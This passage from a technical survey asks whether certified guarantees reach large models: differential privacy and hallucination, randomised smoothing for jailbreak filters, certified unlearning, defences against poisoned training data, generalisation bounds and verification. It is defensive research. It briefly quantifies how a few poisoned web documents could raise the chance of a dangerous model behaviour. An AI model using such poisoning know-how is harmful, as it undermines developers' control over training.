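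*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tests how this affects factual accuracy. The researchers selected 231 Wikipedia articles on science and 124 on AI, all written after the pretraining cutoff of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned GPT-J on these articles mixed with 20,000 others chosen at random, then asked it to write the text of each selected article from its title. An automatic checker split the text into claims and compared them with the real article. The table shows the percentage of claims that the article supported.

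| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's scores by 4 to 5 points, while private fine-tuning raised them by at most 1.5. The differences between the private models and the original GPT-J are small enough to be chance. Human judges also found fewer supported claims in the private model's text on AI topics. The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one, so a developer who checked only perplexity would miss the loss of accuracy. Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

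Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which did about as well as Gemma 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science articles, about the same as VaultGemma, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2's training data ended before anyone had written them. VaultGemma's smaller size may explain part of its gap to Gemma 2 2B.

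When a privately fine-tuned model fails to learn a fact, it tends to state something false instead of leaving the fact out. The study found that these models spread their predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. For example, a model that hasn't learned when a drug was approved will often still give a date.

The researchers also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts. A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights needed even more repetition.

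These thresholds probably overstate the problem for large models. The invented facts amounted to only 580 statements per pass, and a larger dataset would allow much less noise at the same ε. With enough data and compute, a frontier-sized private model might learn a fact from far fewer repetitions. But the limit for a fact that appears in only one record follows from the definition of differential privacy, so scaling cannot remove it.

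## Whether certified guarantees other than privacy reach large models

Private training gets harder as models grow because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. Researchers have also proved guarantees about altered inputs, deleted training data, poisoned training data and performance on new text. Some of these methods add noise elsewhere or add none, so they have different limits.

### Randomised smoothing

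An attacker can often make an image classifier misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change below a certain size can do this. It began as an application of differential privacy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then worked out the largest change the method can guarantee against.

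The method makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the leading class wins with probability at least p_A, and every other class has probability at most p_B. The answer then can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the alteration is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

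Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog", R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by up to 0.64, or a thousand values by 0.02 each, without changing the label.

The proof considers the classifier that is easiest to fool. An alteration of length r shifts every noisy copy by r. The worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that shift, so only the noise along the shift matters. The leading class's share therefore falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and with two classes it stays above one half until r reaches R.

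The formula uses only the votes, so a trillion-parameter model gets the same radius as a small one with the same votes. The model must still recognise noisy inputs, so developers usually train it on noisy examples.

The main drawback is the number of model calls required. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 calls to guess the leading class and 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ImageNet, they chose the noise level to suit each radius.

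| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Fewer calls give a smaller maximum radius. If all the votes agree, 100,000 calls certify a radius of about 3.8σ, and 1,000 calls still certify about 2.5σ. For a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, a single certificate that required reading a 1,000-token prompt 100,000 times would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, as much as some of the smaller training runs in the scaling-law study by McKenna and colleagues.

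Input size matters when an attacker can change every pixel a little. Changing each of d values by t produces a total change of length t√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 covers a change of 1/388 in every value, less than one step on the usual 256-step colour scale. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, with Gaussian noise, the votes alone can't guarantee a larger region.

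Higher resolution partly makes up for this. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels per side, each detail covers 16 times as many pixels, and averaging over them cancels much of the noise. The developer can then add about four times as much noise, which quadruples the radius and keeps the permitted change per pixel constant. This works only if the extra pixels repeat the same information. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes and several negative results about smoothing.

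Text needs a different kind of noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding Gaussian noise to a token has no clear meaning, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier methods that hide random words instead, and notes that their many calls to a large language model take a lot of computation.

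Suppose a filter judges a 100-word prompt from many copies that each show only ten random words. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 73%.

The attack can therefore change at most 27% of the votes. If 80% of the copies of the original prompt count as harmful, at least 53% still do after the attack, so the filter's decision does not change. The guarantee depends on the share of words the attacker changes, and again not on the size of the model.

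Generated text adds another difficulty, because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a separate classifier to judge the answers and assumed a limit on its error rate. They found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples were enough with little loss, and tested the method on current models that take images and text.

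For language models, the certificate's weakness is that it covers only small edits to a particular prompt. Someone who wants harmful help can write a new prompt or add a long passage to an old one.

### Certified unlearning

In the EU and some other places, people can ask a company to erase their data, but a model trained on the data may still contain traces of it. Retraining a large model without that data is very expensive. Certified unlearning instead changes the existing model and uses noise to hide any remaining difference from a retrained one.

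Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define the guarantee as follows. Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm, D the dataset and F the set of records to delete. U provides (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is an algorithm Ā that never uses F and satisfies, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

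and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In their work, Ā retrains without F and then applies the same unlearning procedure. This resembles differential privacy, except that only the deleted records need protection. It doesn't require the model to be useful, since a procedure that replaced all the weights with random numbers would satisfy it perfectly.

*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes two places to add the noise: to the loss before training or to the parameters afterwards. A model trained with differential privacy already provides some unlearning without further work, but deleting k records multiplies ε by about k. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, calculated how many deletions are possible for convex losses if the developer stores nothing about the data except the model. To keep the excess risk below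 α, the limit is about

nεα / √(d log(1/δ)).

With VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is about 8,400 deletions for a model with a billion parameters and 265 for one with a trillion, ignoring constants. No algorithm of this kind can do better on the hardest convex problems.

Keeping the training data can remove the dependence on dimension. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the loss has a single best solution. After a deletion, its algorithm continues training on the remaining data until it is extremely close to the new solution. The result then hardly depends on the starting point, so very little noise can hide the deleted data's remaining influence. The noise variance per parameter is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of parameters, so the total length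 of the noise vector stays constant as models grow. In this setting, a developer can delete a constant fraction of the data at any model size, provided the deleted records resemble the rest. For very unusual records, even one deletion can take longer than retraining.

Neural networks don't have a single best solution. Earlier certified methods for non-convex losses also required the loss to be smooth, and most of them needed to know exactly how smooth. Koloskova and colleagues removed these assumptions. Their method limits the length of the model's weights to C₀ and then fine-tunes on the remaining data, with gradients clipped to C₁ and noise added at every step. At a learning rate γ, the smallest noise variance per parameter in the basic version is

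36 × γ × C₀ × C₁ × log(1/δ) / ε².

This formula doesn't contain d, but every parameter receives noise, so the length of the noise vector again grows with √d. One test used a standard deviation of 0.25 on a network with 20,000 parameters. The noise added at each step had a length of about 35, while the length of the original weight vector could be at most 20. With a billion parameters, the same standard deviation would give a noise length of about 7,900.

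Accuracy collapsed during the noisy steps, but further training restored it. The method needed 23 passes over the data to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for retraining. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the saving to knowledge that survived the noise. That is hard to reconcile with the run they show in detail, where a strong penalty halved the weights at each of 30 steps. This would shrink the original weights to about a billionth of their size, so the random weights left by the noise may simply have been a better starting point than those used for retraining.

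The paper also tests a small three-layer network trained on top of a frozen ResNet-18 that was pretrained on public images. Unlearning was about 10% faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it took 32 passes instead of 34. The paper names dimension as an obstacle to very large models.

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied this approach to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with several million parameters. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 further steps. They also explain that the approach can't save much time because the certificate has to hold for any starting weights within the length limit, including random ones. If a few steps reliably produced a good model from the trained weights, the same steps would do nearly as well from random weights, and retraining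 would be just as fast.

They divide the parameters into two to ten blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which shortens the noise vector at each step. They also replace the worst-case distance between the original and retrained models with an estimate from ten pairs of training runs. When they deleted one class of CIFAR-10 images, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% test accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%. The certificate is valid only if the estimated distance is right, and ten pairs of training runs would take far too much compute for a frontier-sized model.

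The survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) reports that most unlearning methods for language models lack such certificates. One reason is that practical methods often avoid using the full training data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that certified methods usually need more data than the records to be deleted.

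Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show why this can be unavoidable. Different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the numbers 1, 2, 9 both have a median of 2. After someone deletes the 2, the medians are 2 and 5. An algorithm given only the old median and the deleted number can't compute the new median. To make such deletions possible, a model may have to store more about its training data.

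A weaker guarantee may be easier to extend to language models. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that unlearned and retrained models give to each example. They measure the difference between the two score distributions on a scale from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they don't overlap. Their theory gives an upper limit of about 0.10, but they measured about 0.11, so its assumptions, such as bell-shaped score distributions, may hold only approximately. They tested the method on both text generation and classification. A bound on an example's score doesn't limit what the weights reveal about that example in other ways, such as through a paraphrase.

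### Poisoned training data

An attacker may add harmful examples to the training data, perhaps by publishing them on the web. Differential privacy limits the effect of a few such examples, but the effective ε again grows in proportion to their number. Suppose a dangerous behaviour would otherwise appear in one training run in a million. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, five poisoned sequences could raise that chance to about 2%, and with seven the guarantee no longer usefully limits it. An ε of 0.02 would be needed to limit the effect of 100 sequences to a factor of e².

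Partitioning the data can tolerate more poisoned records without adding any noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the data among classifiers that vote, as PATE does with its teachers. If 200 of 250 classifiers vote for "7" and 50 for "1", each poisoned record can flip at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 150 by two, so changing the answer takes at least 75 poisoned records.

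The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images (about 0.8% of the training set) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine (about 0.02%) on CIFAR-10. Harder tasks need more data per classifier, so the data is split into fewer parts and fewer classifiers vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the share of certified images by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

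*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested the approach on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, a larger dataset than earlier evaluations used. The certificates can also overstate how much an attack could lower a model's overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) explains that certified accuracy is calculated by checking each test example separately, whereas a real attacker would have to change many answers with the same set of poisoned records.

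The main obstacle for a language model is the same shortage of text that limits PATE. Protecting even a unanimous vote against 500 poisoned documents takes more than 1,000 models, and splitting VaultGemma's dataset among them would give each enough text for a model of only about 650 million parameters. Each certificate would also cover only one vote, such as the choice of a single token.

### Generalisation bounds for language models

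A model can predict its training text well because it has learned how language works or because it has memorised the text. A generalisation bound limits how much worse its average loss can be on new data from the same source. The bound is uninformative if the resulting limit on loss is no lower than the loss from random guessing.

Compression bounds use the length of the shortest available description of the model. Suppose someone can describe the trained model in K bits, using a code chosen before training, and the loss ranges over an interval of width W. With n independent examples and a failure probability of p, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most

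W × √((K ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / (2n)).

Any single model is unlikely to look much better on a large sample than it really is. But K bits can describe about 2^K different models, and the more models training can produce, the more likely one is to look good by luck. The table applies the formula to a billion-parameter model, in units of W. The last column treats tokens as if they were independent examples.

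| Description of the model | 10 million documents | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 24 | 0.74 |
| 2 bits per parameter | 8.3 | 0.26 |
| 1 million bits in total | 0.19 | 0.006 |

When each training example is a document, only extreme compression gives a useful bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained useful bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters. Its method, SubLoRA, describes low-rank corrections with a much shorter list of numbers. The method also mixes each prediction with a small share of random guessing, because the loss, and therefore W, could otherwise be unbounded. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

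But the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) therefore used tokens as the examples. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the formula for independent examples doesn't apply directly. The paper instead used martingales, sequences in which each new step averages to zero given everything before it. Here, each step is the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value. Having far more examples meant that the models needed much less compression, and the paper obtained informative bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text.

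The number of bits per training token matters more here than the number of parameters. A trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 was, would have a penalty of about 0.21W by the simple formula if it were compressed to 2 bits per parameter. Size therefore isn't an obvious barrier if the dataset grows with the model and the compressed model still works well.

PAC-Bayes bounds are related but use noise. They apply to a model whose weights are drawn from a distribution centred on the trained values, and replace the description length with the distance between this distribution and one fixed before training. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, this distance is ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²), where w and w₀ are their centres. More noise improves the bound by reducing this distance, but makes the model less accurate.

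These bounds cover only average loss. A model can satisfy them and still reveal a secret, state falsehoods or follow harmful instructions, because such cases may make up a tiny part of the average. The bounds also don't apply when users' prompts differ from the training text. The token-level version covers even less, because it concerns other possible next tokens in the same contexts, not new documents.

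### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a network meets a written rule for every input in a given region, without noise or random sampling. The rule might be that changing each pixel of an image by at most 1/255 never changes the network's answer.

The simplest method calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, each part of max(0, x) + max(0, −x) ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives 0 to 2, although the sum never exceeds 1. If the verifier treats negative and positive x separately, it finds the correct range of 0 to 1 in both cases.

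Modern verifiers use tighter ranges and split the problem into cases only when necessary. Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce about a billion. The number of undecided neurons tends to grow with the size of the network and of the input region.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest between 13 such tools. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many. The contest also included vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with about 70,000 parameters. To make these easier to verify, their designers had reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation.

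Parameter count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists eleven VGG-16 problems that the tool α,β-CROWN solved, nine of them in under 20 seconds. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. The 2026 contest included image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary.

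The method is far from verifying a whole language model. In the contest's language test, a large model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. For a chatbot, even writing the rule to verify would be difficult, because nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful.

The table compares the five guarantees.

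| Guarantee | What it certifies | What makes it harder | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Small changes to one input don't change the answer | Model calls; input size, if every value can change | Current vision-language models |
| Certified unlearning | The model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data | Parameters; number of deletions | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, with millions of parameters |
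| Certified poisoning defences | A limited number of poisoned records can't change one prediction | Data per model; number of models to run | Image classifiers on low-resolution ImageNet |
| Generalisation bounds | Average loss on new data is close to training loss | Bits needed to describe the model, relative to the number of examples | LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion parameters |
| Formal verification | A written rule holds for every input in a region | Undecided neurons; size of the input region | VGG-16, with 138 million parameters |
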